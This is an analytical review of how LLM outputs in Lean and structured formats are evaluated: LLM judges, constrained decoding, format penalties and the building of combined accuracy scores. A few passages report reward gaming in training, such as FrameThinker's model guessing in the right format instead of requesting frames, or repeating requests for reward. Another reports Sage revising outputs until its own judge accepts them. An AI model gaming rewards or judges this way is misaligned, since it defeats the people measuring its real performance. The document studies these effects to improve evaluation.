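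The alternative is to have a judge compare the English and the Lean directly. Patel and colleagues, who created the MathAtlas benchmark, tested judges on 200 graduate-level definitions and statements that gpt-oss-120b had translated into Lean. All the translations compiled, and annotators had labelled each one as faithful or not. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate judge, but its prompt contained examples from MathAtlas, which gave it some help with this material.

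Other judges did much worse than earlier tests would have predicted. CriticLean 14B, a model trained to criticise Lean translations, was 82% and 84% accurate on two existing tests with easier mathematics, but only 56% accurate on the MathAtlas statements. Patel and colleagues had chosen the sample to better balance faithful and unfaithful translations, so guessing would have done almost as well. The accuracy of the 32B version dropped less, to 75%, and they used it as the judge in their main experiments.

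A judge's accuracy can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the choice of model. When Patel and colleagues replaced a published prompt with their own, Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 57% to 71% on the MathAtlas statements but fell from 82% to 59% on one of the older tests. An accuracy figure for a judge is therefore specific to the prompt and the kind of mathematics it was measured with.

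### Judges that name the error

A grade of 6 out of 10 doesn't indicate what is wrong with a translation. Wang and colleagues trained a model, FormalRx-8B, to give a verdict, name the type of error, quote the faulty part of the Lean code and propose a correction. They distinguish 28 types of error in three groups:

- *Semantic errors* change the mathematical content, for example by using "and" instead of "implies" or confusing a bound with a maximum.
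- *Constraint errors* change when the statement applies, for example by omitting the condition that a variable is positive or starting a sum at the wrong number.
- *Implementation errors* come from differences between Lean and ordinary notation. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers.

FormalRx-8B's developers created its training data by having Claude Sonnet 4 introduce a specific type of error into each of a set of translations they considered correct. They kept only the altered translations that still compiled. On 7,030 held-out examples, FormalRx-8B identified the type of error much better than general models did. It located the error in 75% of cases and corrected it in 73%.

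Its verdicts are less impressive than they first appear. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.88, which combines precision P (here, the share of flagged translations that are really wrong) and recall R (the share of wrong translations that the judge flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

About three quarters of the translations in this test are wrong, so a judge that flagged every translation would have a precision of about 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.86. On two outside tests with naturally occurring errors, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA, FormalRx-8B scored 0.60 and 0.50.

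The share of errors a judge catches and the share of good translations it wrongly flags are more informative measures. The next table gives approximate values for both, calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Wang and colleagues report. ConsistencyCheck consists of translations from two older benchmarks, labelled by human experts.

| Judge | FormalRx test: errors caught | FormalRx test: good translations flagged | ConsistencyCheck: errors caught | ConsistencyCheck: good translations flagged |
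|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | 84% | 18% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 23% | 49% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 55% | 68% | 8% |

GPT-5-mini flagged more than half of the translations labeled correct in one test and only 8% in the other. Some of those labels may have been wrong. Wang and colleagues took their correct examples from existing collections, including ProverBench, which contains unsound axioms. Others came from comments in Mathlib, and a comment may leave out conditions that the theorem includes. Even if the labels were right, a judge's false-alarm rate on one dataset can't be assumed to hold on another.

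All three judges also missed more errors on ConsistencyCheck than on the FormalRx test. An error that a model planted in a correct statement may be easier to spot than one a translator made by accident. The list of error types may still be useful when the verdict is wrong, because it makes the judge give a specific claim. A person or a short Lean test can check the claim that a subtraction in the natural numbers gives 0, but nobody can check a score of 6 on its own.

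### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends first on whether there is a trustworthy reference formalization. If there is, someone has already done the hard part, deciding what the English means. The model's formal statement then only has to be compared with the reference, and a program can sometimes prove that the two are equivalent. Evaluators can check the reference carefully once and use it to test every model, while an LLM judge has to interpret the English again for each output.

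For logical formulas in a fragment like the one in LogicSkills, an evaluator with a reference has little reason to use anything but a solver. A benchmark can also ask for countermodels, which don't need a reference. For planning problems, Planetarium's algorithm is the best choice in the domains it covers. In other domains, counting the translations whose facts match the reference's gives only a minimum for the number that are correct. Rosa and colleagues suggest checking whether a plan for the generated problem also solves the reference problem and vice versa, which would work more widely. This test would catch many wrong goals, but it could accept a wrong translation because two different problems can share a plan.

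Checking a Lean translation requires several methods, even when there is a reference statement to compare it with. If a suitably restricted prover can prove each statement from the other, that is strong evidence that the translation is right. A counterexample to the translation shows that it is wrong, provided that the reference is true. Translations with neither result are undecided, and a judge or a person has to read them. Counting them as failures would repeat the mistake of treating a solver's timeout as a refutation. If the statement belongs in an existing library, the theorems that depend on it provide further evidence, especially about whether other people can use it.

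Similarity scores are unsuitable for any of these tasks. They can't even reliably identify outputs for a person to read, because a formula with the wrong quantifier can score 0.99.

If there is no reference, an LLM judge is usually the only affordable option for a large benchmark. The evaluator should then have people label a sample of the same kind of mathematics, translated by the same systems, and report how often the judge makes each type of mistake. Comparing two models' translations can also help. If Lean proves one translation and refutes the other, at least one must be unfaithful, even if the judge accepted both. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have copied the same error from the textbook.

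## Whether improving the form of outputs improves their logic

Two results in earlier sections suggest that better form doesn't always bring better logic. Without the worked example in the ontology prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote more well-formed derivations but far fewer correct ones. With compiler feedback, GPT-5.2 produced many more good Lean translations, but also many more that compiled but were wrong. Engineers have more direct ways to improve form, such as software that prevents a model from writing malformed output and training that rewards the required format.

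### Blocking tokens that break the grammar

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token. In *constrained decoding*, before the software picks, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose a calendar program needs the length of a meeting as a whole number of minutes. The model gives a probability of 50% to "30", 20% to "180" and 30% to "half". The grammar rules out "half", which raises the probability of "30" to 71% and "180" to 29%. Any answer the model finishes must be well formed, because forbidden tokens were never available. But both numbers obey the grammar, and the program that blocks tokens has no information about how long the user wanted the meeting to be.

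A more detailed grammar can exclude more wrong answers, but some requirements are hard to express in one. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) asked models to write proofs in JSON that followed a schema, which lists the required fields and their types. The schema could not express the rule that each step may cite only earlier steps, so they checked afterwards that the proofs followed it.

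Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that, under certain conditions, blocking tokens cannot lower accuracy. Let P be the probability that the model writes the correct answer in the required format. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step on the way to that answer. Constrained decoding changes the probability of the correct answer to

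P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens. No Z is greater than 1, so the result is at least P. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer, and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

The proof also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 14, and a model writes "The answer is 14" 60% of the time, `{"answer": 14}` 10% of the time, and `{"answer": 12}` 30% of the time. If a grammar restricts the output to JSON, the model can't write the sentence, and the two objects appear 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy then rises from 10% to 25% under a strict parser, but falls from 70% to 25% under a grader who accepts the right answer in any form.

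### Valid objects with wrong answers

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured form and correctness separately in three small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 simple problems, such as two-step arithmetic, tracking objects and evaluating logical expressions. One version of the test requested JSON in the prompt, while another used constrained decoding to enforce a schema with room only for the answer.

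| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Well formed but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema eliminated malformed output without producing any more usable right answers, but the effect varied by task. In arithmetic, right answers in any form fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. For logical expressions, usable right answers rose from 27.2% to 33.3%, because without enforcement the models had often put the right value in a malformed object. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, wrote JSON so poorly that enforcement made it more accurate overall.

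Ray's most striking result comes from a test of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every object was well formed in both conditions, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with instructions alone to 48.0% with an enforced schema. All 104 incorrect objects under the schema had the wrong duration. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes with Leo and the model booked 180.

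Blocking tokens cannot by itself explain this drop. The decoder has nothing to block when an output already obeys the grammar, yet at least 87 requests that had produced correct objects now produced wrong ones. The decoder may have enforced something that the validity test did not, such as a particular order of fields, or the prompts or software may have differed. A software problem is plausible because the errors are concentrated in one field, and because SmolLM2's accuracy in the main experiment depended on which of two programs ran it. The result is weak evidence that strict formats damage reasoning, but it still matters to engineers because a test for valid JSON would have missed every one of these errors.

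### Correcting the format through the prompt

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone and colleagues also compared constrained decoding with better instructions. They ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the 1,319 arithmetic word problems in the GSM8K test set. The table shows how often the answer was both correct and in valid JSON.

| Model | Short request for JSON | Constrained decoding | Optimised prompt |
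|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 85.8% |

The middle column is not a fair test of constrained decoding, because the prompt didn't mention the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left this combination out of its experiments because it produces incoherent output. Something similar seems to have happened here, since 52.4% of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates.

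Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the optimised prompts by revising the instructions over several rounds, based on each model's successes and failures. For Gemma, the crucial addition was an instruction to leave out the code-block markers around the JSON. This raised its score from 0% to about 80% on a validation set, and the final prompt reached 87.4% on the test problems. But under a more forgiving parser, Gemma had already been getting 88.4% of the test problems right. The whole gain came from form, although a reader who saw only the joint scores might think Gemma had become much better at arithmetic.

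Llama's results on MATH, a harder set of problems, are more difficult to interpret because the optimised prompt also changed the notation for answers. The first prompt suggested LaTeX, in which commands begin with a backslash, while the optimised prompt asked for plain text, such as "3/4". Valid JSON rose from 47.4% to 77.9% of outputs, and the joint score from 8.5% to 39.0%, so the share of correct answers among valid outputs rose from 18% to 50%. That increase could reflect better mathematics, or the new notation may have preserved answers that the model was already getting right. A backslash has a special meaning in JSON, and a parser reads the first two characters of `\frac` as a control character, so an object can be valid while its answer is garbled.

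Even with the optimised prompts, a model sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning but put a different value in the answer field. An LLM judge found this in 1.5% to 1.8% of the remaining failures.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to use formats such as JSON. Canoğlu and Qara cite one reason from that study, which is that a model may give its answer before its reasoning and so commit to it before writing any working.

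Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*, appeared in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Nguyen and colleagues cite it for the objection that the original comparison was unfair. If the structured and unstructured versions use different prompts, the prompts rather than constrained decoding may explain a difference in accuracy.

Lee and colleagues therefore separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open models answered questions in mathematics, science and logic in ordinary prose, then with a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt and constrained decoding. If an output didn't parse, the researchers tried to recover the answer in other ways. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, the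 effect was present with the request alone.

The paper concludes that most of the loss comes from the prompt. This is true of its results overall, but enforcement can still add considerably to the loss. For mathematics in JSON, the average loss across the six models was 6.6 points with the prompt alone and 11.0 points with enforcement.

This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, and their models had to reason inside the format, so the format could also change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues ran a test closer to the conditions of their proof. A model reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of several names, and a second model extracted the answer from that reasoning. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for the six Qwen models they tested. However, besides enforcing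 a format, the constraints used information such as the type or length of a valid answer to exclude some wrong ones. That gives the decoder part of the answer, so the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning.

Both sides found that models do better if they can reason before they have to follow a format. *The Format Tax* reports that formatting the answer in a second step recovers most of the lost accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the second step recovered 87% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku. In the same paper's test, GPT-4o-mini had to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call that left no room for visible working, and its accuracy was 10%. Ray, who recommends letting models reason freely and applying format constraints afterwards, found in a small comparison of his own that accuracy was 40.7% when models reasoned first and 26.8% when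 they had to fill in an answer-only schema at once.

Requesting a format no longer hurts performance much in some newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did at least as well on average with a requested format as without one. Enforcing a format can still do serious harm. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when an XML grammar constrained its answers.

A November 2026 study by Canoğlu and Qara shows that even an elaborate format need not reduce accuracy. Five models wrote proofs as JSON objects in which every goal, step and verdict began with a field for free-text reasoning. On average, the models were as accurate as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on the logic dataset ProverQA, and 0.4 to 1.4 points more accurate on three others. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed correction.

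The ordinary version also returned an object with two fields, so the comparison isn't with completely free text. The effect also varied between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 6.1 points on ProverQA and gained 5.5 on FOLIO. The proof format did little harm, but it didn't make the models better at logic. Accuracy on ProverQA was 65.0% with or without it, and reached 78.8% only when a theorem prover checked the steps and tried to settle the cases the model had answered "uncertain".

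### Paying for format during training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program gives each a score, called a reward. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward often includes some credit for format, because a program may not be able to grade a malformed answer.

This credit can teach a model to avoid difficult work. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu et al., 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model could request more frames before answering, but a badly written request would earn no reward. It could instead guess immediately in the right format.

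Suppose a right answer and the right format are worth one point each. A guess among five options earns 1.2 points on average, one for format and 0.2 for the chance of being right. A well-formed request for frames raises the chance of being right to 60%, but half of the model's requests are malformed and earn nothing. Asking for frames therefore earns an average of 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 points, so guessing earns more. Without the credit for format, guessing earns 0.2 points and asking for frames earns 0.3.

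He and colleagues observed this effect in a model that answers questions about videos and can request frames. With a format reward, the model stopped requesting frames early in training. They removed the reward, since a malformed request already ended the attempt and lost the credit for a correct answer. They also tried rewarding every request regardless of the outcome, and the model learned to repeat the same request over and over. Formal proof is a different task, but a model that has to write Lean faces a similar choice if a well-formed guess earns credit and a failed attempt at a proof earns none.

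*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by scoring proofs separately. The model receives premises and a statement in Lean and must decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. It writes one section for each possibility, with a Lean proof in the "true" or "false" section if it claims to have one, and then gives a final answer. A response with a missing, repeated or misplaced section gets no format credit. A correct final answer gets separate credit.

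Each section also has separate rewards for the right verdict, for a proof that Lean accepts, and for consistency between its verdict, its proof and the final answer. If the model marks a true statement as proved but Lean rejects the proof, the "true" section earns credit for its verdict but not for the proof or for consistency. During training, each section's rewards apply only to its own text. When Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards of the "true" and "false" sections, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 72.8%.

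A well-formed guess still earns format credit in this scheme. But once every answer in a group has the right form, they all receive the same format credit, so it no longer affects which answers score above average. The risk of rewarding guesses for their form is therefore greatest early in training, when the model still makes many formatting errors.

### How much of the gain is format?

Gemma's rise from 0% to 87.4% shows how much a model can gain by learning only to write its answers differently. Reinforcement learning might produce the same kind of gain, and accuracy under a strict parser wouldn't distinguish it from an improvement in logic. The clearest test would be to train a second copy of the model with rewards for format alone and compare the two.

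Chen and colleagues provide a less direct test. Qwen3-8B answered 90.0% of their logic questions correctly before training and 92.7% after training with rewards for the right answer and format. When they replaced the rewards with random numbers, accuracy still rose to 91.9%. The 0.76-point difference between the two training runs is about 13 of the 1,700 questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

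The difference has been interpreted as a sign that meaningful rewards matter, but most of the gain also appeared when the rewards were random numbers. An improvement after training is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to reason from the rewards. The result doesn't show that the model was learning the format either, because random rewards don't favour well-formed answers.

The repair data also help separate gains in form from gains in logic. Over several rounds of feedback from Lean, the share of formalizations that passed rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, and the share of proofs that passed rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. If a proof could pass only when its formalization did, the success rate among problems whose formalization passed rose only from 73% to 77%. Most of the additional proofs would then have come from getting more problems into a form in which Lean could check a proof. The problems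 that needed repair may also have been harder, in which case the small rise would understate how much the proofs improved.

### Plausible text and valid arguments

Improving the form of a language model's outputs may not improve their logic, partly because models first learn to predict text, and text can be plausible without being valid. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) illustrates this with *base models*, which have had no further training to follow instructions or give correct answers.

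Given the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", a model can complete the argument by finding the name that has appeared only once, Sam, and copying the words that followed it. The result, "Sam made dinner", is a valid conclusion. If the second premise is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same procedure produces "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow.

Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 pairs of arguments like these. Most models usually gave the copied conclusion in both cases. Gemma 3 1B gave it much less often in the invalid cases, but tended to write other irrelevant or invalid conclusions instead.

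Better training text wouldn't completely solve the problem, because even good textbooks include bad arguments as examples of common mistakes. A base model that reproduces such an argument is doing what its training rewarded. It may still learn logic, because much of its training text consists of sound reasoning, and knowing what follows from what should help to predict how that reasoning continues. Chan and colleagues accept that a base model's scores on reasoning tests are often a useful guide to how well it will do after further training, but they object to treating its wrong answers as failed attempts at right ones.

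Findings about base models may not apply to models that have had further training, which is meant to favour correct answers. How much that training encourages valid reasoning depends on what the reward checks. A reward for the final answer gives equal credit to a valid argument and an invalid one that reaches the same conclusion. It encourages valid steps only indirectly, because invalid steps are more likely to lead to wrong answers. A reward for proofs that Lean accepts encourages validity directly, but if the model also writes the formal statement to be proved, the reward doesn't encourage it to translate the original problem faithfully.

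Further training doesn't eliminate the kind of mistake the base models made. Inferring that Ann had lunch because Sam made dinner is the same fallacy that Gemini 3.1 Pro committed in one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proofs, although the model rejected the step when given it alone.

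## How scores that combine form and correctness are built and compared

Whether a new prompt or training method seems to have improved a model's logic can depend on how the evaluator combines two verdicts on each output, one on its form and one on its correctness. Let F mean that an output is well formed and C that it is correct. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are well formed, 50 are correct and 30 are both. The evaluator can then report any of four rates:

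| Rate | Symbol | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rate | P(F) | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Conditional accuracy | P(C given F) | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Joint accuracy | P(F and C) | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Recovered accuracy | P(C) | 50 / 100 | 50% |

Recovered accuracy requires some way to grade malformed outputs, such as a more forgiving parser. Papers often call any of the last three rates "accuracy", so readers have to check which outputs the evaluator counted.

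### Which rates can be multiplied

The format rate times conditional accuracy always equals joint accuracy:

P(F) × P(C given F) = P(F and C), or 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30.

Multiplying the format rate by recovered accuracy gives 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is higher than the actual joint accuracy of 0.30. The product equals joint accuracy only if form and correctness are independent, meaning that malformed outputs are correct as often as well-formed ones. In this example, all 20 malformed outputs are correct, but only 30 of the 80 well-formed ones are.

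P(F) and P(C) alone determine only a range for joint accuracy. It can't be higher than the smaller of the two, or lower than P(F) + P(C) − 1. In this example, the range is 30% to 50%, and joint accuracy is at the minimum of 30%.

Galeone and colleagues, who asked models for mathematical answers in JSON, write their main score as task accuracy times JSON validity. This is correct for a single output, where each factor is 0 or 1 and the product is 1 only if both conditions hold. Joint accuracy over many outputs is the average of these products, which generally differs from the product of the two averages.

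The error from multiplying the compilation and faithfulness rates varies between systems. Hirtz and colleagues report how many translations compiled, how many a judge considered faithful, and how many passed both tests. On 175 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 48.0% of translations by the specialised model Goedel-Formalizer-V2 compiled, the judge considered 15.4% faithful, and 10.3% passed both tests. The product of the first two rates is only 7.4%. For Sage, the team's own system, 83.4% compiled, the judge considered 72.6% faithful, and 60.0% passed both tests, which is close to the product of 60.5%. Using the product would therefore have overstated Sage's lead over Goedel.

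### Ranking the ontology models

The proofs about the medical ontology Snomed CT show how much the choice of rate can matter. The next table gives results with inference rules in the prompt for all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested. Only fully correct derivations count as correct. Joint accuracy is the format rate times conditional accuracy, and the last column is the average of the format rate and joint accuracy.

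| Model | Format rate | Conditional accuracy | Joint accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.4% | 93.5% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% | 72.1% | 53.2% | 63.4% |
| Magistral Small | 33.7% | 32.7% | 11.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 51.6% | 8.5% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.4% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 52.5% |
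| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.7% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 15.7% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 8.5% |

Qwen2.5-32B has the highest format rate and the second-lowest joint accuracy. Qwen3-8B comes third in conditional accuracy, although it wrote only about 30 correct derivations for 350 problems.

Averaging the format rate and joint accuracy gives Qwen2.5-32B 53% and Magistral 22%, even though Magistral wrote more valid proofs. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's score comes from writing the three headings. A model that always wrote the headings but never produced a valid derivation would score 50%. Magistral would score higher than Qwen2.5-32B only if form counted for less than about 6% of the score.

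Joint accuracy doesn't have this problem, because a wrong derivation earns nothing for being well formed. But it can't separate models with similar scores. The four models that score between 6.6% and 8.5% are only about seven derivations apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

The joint scores are also approximate, because some of the published percentages are slightly inconsistent with each other. Magistral's format rate implies 118 well-formed outputs, but no whole number of correct derivations out of 118 gives its conditional accuracy of 32.68%, while 50 out of 153 does. Yang and colleagues may have graded some derivations in outputs that failed the format test. Counting those would raise Magistral's score to 50 out of 350, or 14.3%. Making the corresponding adjustment to every row doesn't change the order of the models.

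### Which outputs the conditional score leaves out

Conditional accuracy can rise without the model solving any more problems. Adding the inference rules to o4-mini's prompt raised its conditional accuracy from 86% to 93%, which looks like an improvement in logic. The approximate counts behind those percentages suggest another explanation:

| o4-mini's outputs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
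| Correct derivations | 277 | 273 |
| Well formed but incorrect | 45 | 19 |
| Malformed | 28 | 58 |

The number of correct derivations fell slightly, but conditional accuracy rose because there were fewer well-formed wrong derivations. The number of malformed outputs grew by about as much as the number of well-formed wrong derivations fell. The rules may have led o4-mini to write malformed outputs for problems it would otherwise have got wrong. They may also have corrected some derivations and spoiled others. Only a comparison of individual problems could show which happened.

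Conditional accuracy, measured only on well-formed outputs, is subject to a selection effect because those outputs are not a random sample and may come disproportionately from easier problems. Two models with the same conditional accuracy may therefore have been graded on very different sets of problems.

If nobody grades the malformed outputs, recovered accuracy could be anywhere from joint accuracy (if they are all wrong) to joint accuracy plus the malformed share (if they are all right). For o4-mini with the rules, that range is 78% to 95%. For Qwen3-8B, it is 9% to 92%, so its conditional accuracy of 51.6% is very weak evidence of how well it would do if all its outputs were readable.

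Leaving out malformed outputs has little effect on a score when there are very few of them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models judge responsibility and blame, excluded the 1.51% of answers from which it could not extract a label. These missing answers could change the overall share of correct answers by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The paper still reports each model's share of valid outputs, and warns against judging a model that seldom gives a usable answer by its agreement score alone.

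Another option is to exclude models with low format rates. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), which tests whether models recognise human values, reports joint accuracy for all 21 of its model runs but limits its analysis of meaning to runs with at least 80% valid outputs. This excluded one run, which had 57.7% valid outputs. The next lowest had 94.8%, so a 90% threshold would have excluded the same run. An 80% threshold would work badly for the ontology proofs, because it would keep Qwen2.5-32B and exclude Qwen3-32B, which wrote about eight times as many correct derivations.

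### A sixteenfold gain that was closer to fivefold

Confusing conditional accuracy with joint accuracy can greatly exaggerate an effect. Yang and colleagues reported that adding a worked example to Qwen3-32B's prompt raised its accuracy sixteenfold, from 3.82% to 61.95%. They call both figures "weighted", meaning multiplied by the format rate, but 61.95% is the conditional accuracy, as noted earlier. Multiplying it by the format rate of 29.71% gives a joint accuracy of 18.4%.

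If 3.82% is correctly weighted, the worked example multiplied joint accuracy by 4.8. If 3.82% is unweighted, like the figure it is compared with, the comparison is consistent but concerns conditional accuracy. Joint accuracy without the example would then have been lower than 3.82%, so the increase would have been more than 4.8-fold, but less than sixteenfold because the format rate was higher without the example. The example clearly helped, but the published comparison doesn't establish a sixteenfold rise in the share of problems that Qwen3-32B solved.

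### Content accuracy in DICE

The name of a score can also be misleading. In *DICE* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a large model answers questions in ordinary prose, and a small model is trained to rewrite the answers in XML or another prescribed format. *DICE* reports *format accuracy* and *content accuracy*. Content accuracy is joint accuracy, although it sounds like recovered accuracy, because a malformed output counts as wrong whatever answer it contains.

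The table shows four models' results on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. When working on their own, the models saw two examples and then had to write XML. For the last column, they answered in prose, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote their answers.

| Model | Format accuracy alone | Content accuracy alone | Content accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.6% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
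| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 52.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.4% | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.8% | 4.2% | 79.8% |

Qwen2.5-72B goes from last on its own to first with the rewriter. A reader who didn't see the format rate might conclude that it is far worse at mathematics than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The rewriter may have favoured Qwen2.5-72B somewhat, because it was trained on that model's answers, but this can't explain why the model did so badly on its own.

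Most of the increase from 4.2% to 79.8% probably came from better-formed outputs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the small model solved only 25.8% of the problems by itself, although 98.0% of its outputs were well formed. As the score rose, accuracy among well-formed outputs fell from about 88% to 80%. The 88% comes from only about 24 outputs, which may have been for easier problems, so the fall doesn't mean the rewriter damaged the mathematics.

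Li and colleagues also compared each prose answer with its rewritten version and counted how many answers stayed right, stayed wrong, became right, or became wrong. The rewriter made a right answer wrong in less than 2% of cases on every dataset. This comparison helps explain the gain better than content accuracy does, because it separates correcting an answer from changing its format.

Joint accuracy, and therefore the ranking, also depends on the required format and the parser. Without the rewriter, Qwen2.5-72B's content accuracy on the same problems was 7.6% in JSON and 0% in YAML. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar difference on an ordinary multiple-choice science test, where a fixed extraction rule failed on 98.7% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers but on none of EuroLLM 9B's.

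Li and colleagues trained with a reward that gives one point for the right format and one for the right answer. If the answer counts only when the output is well formed, the average reward is P(F) + P(F and C). This is twice the average in the ontology table, so ranking models by it would again put Qwen2.5-32B ahead of Magistral.

### Correctness in MathAtlas

Patel and colleagues test translation into Lean with their benchmark MathAtlas, and they publish all three rates that can be calculated without judging code that doesn't compile. "Compiles" is the format rate, "faithful" is the share of compiling translations that a judge accepts, and "correct" is the share of all translations that compile and are accepted by the judge.

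This makes it possible to see why a score changed. With better examples in the prompt, the model gpt-oss-120b improved on both definitions and theorem-like statements, but for different reasons:

| Task | Prompt | Compiles | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | No examples | 13.4% | 49.3% | 6.6% |
| Definitions | Tuned prompt and examples | 28.5% | 58.5% | 16.7% |
| Statements | No examples | 14.3% | 47.6% | 6.8% |
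| Statements | Tuned prompt and examples | 21.7% | 35.9% | 7.8% |

For definitions, more translations compiled, and a larger share of those were faithful. For statements, more translations compiled, but a smaller share of those were faithful, so the overall share of correct translations barely rose. The change to the prompt may have made some translations less faithful, or it may have got more translations of difficult statements to compile without making them faithful, but the table doesn't show which.

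Publishing all three rates also lets readers check the arithmetic. ReForm 8B, which scored best on statements, produced translations that compiled 19.0% of the time, and 48.4% of those were faithful. That means 9.2% were both, but the paper gives 9.8%, so at least one of the three figures is slightly wrong. ReForm 8B comes first either way, since no other system was correct more than 7.8% of the time.

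A model can't raise its true joint accuracy by producing more code that compiles and is wrong. It can raise its measured score that way if the judge makes mistakes. With e again standing for the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, and m and f for the judge's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, the measured score is

P(F) × [(1 − e)(1 − f) + em].

Each additional unfaithful translation that compiles adds m, the rate at which the judge accepts unfaithful translations, to the expected number of successes. Suppose a system's compile rate rises from 30% to 80%, and all the additional translations that compile are unfaithful. If the judge accepts 10% of them, the measured success rate still rises by five percentage points. Comparisons between systems with very different compile rates therefore need an estimate of m.

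### Joint success in Sage

Hirtz and colleagues use a similar score, in which a translation succeeds if it compiles and a separate model, Gemma4-31B, judges it faithful in all four assessments. Their results show that the choice of judge can matter a lot.

Sage has its own judge, whose criticism guides repairs. The table shows results for 300 competition problems for which the system also received a written solution. Both versions of Sage's translation process received compiler feedback, but only one also received the judge's criticism.

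| Feedback | Compiles and passes internal judge | Compiles and passes external judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Compiler and internal judge | 93.7% | 77.3% |

With compiler feedback alone, the internal and external judges' scores were nearly the same. After Sage revised its translations to pass the internal judge, the internal score rose by 19.0 percentage points, while the external score rose by 2.3, or about seven problems. Some of the difference may come from good translations that the external judge wrongly rejected. But most of the internal gain is poor evidence of better translation, because Sage kept revising until it passed that judge. Hirtz and colleagues label the internal score an optimisation target and use the external score as their main result.

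A joint score also doesn't measure requirements left out of its definition. Most of the competition problems are questions, such as "find n if 4ⁿ = 64²". A translation can include the answer, n = 6, or leave it open by stating only that exactly one n satisfies the equation. When the systems had no written solution, a version that translated in a single step, with the same two kinds of feedback, scored 55.3%, compared with 50.3% for Sage. But 70.9% of the single-step version's translations contained an answer, compared with 2.7% of Sage's. When Hirtz and colleagues counted only successes without an answer, Sage scored 48.7% and the single-step version scored 18.0%.

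There is a good reason to exclude translations that contain answers, since 48.5% of the answers in the single-step version's compiling translations were false. But about half were true, and a theorem that states the right answer can be more useful to a prover than one that leaves it open. Hirtz and colleagues point out that open versions can be too easy. Suppose the problem is to find every x for which x² − 4 = 0, and the formal statement says only that there is a set containing exactly those numbers. A prover can define the set as "all x for which x² − 4 = 0" and finish without finding 2 or −2.

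Neither ranking is wrong. The score that allows answers measures whether a translation compiles and satisfies the external judge, while the other also measures whether the system refrained from answering the question. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand whether answering is part of the task, especially when that decision reverses the ranking.

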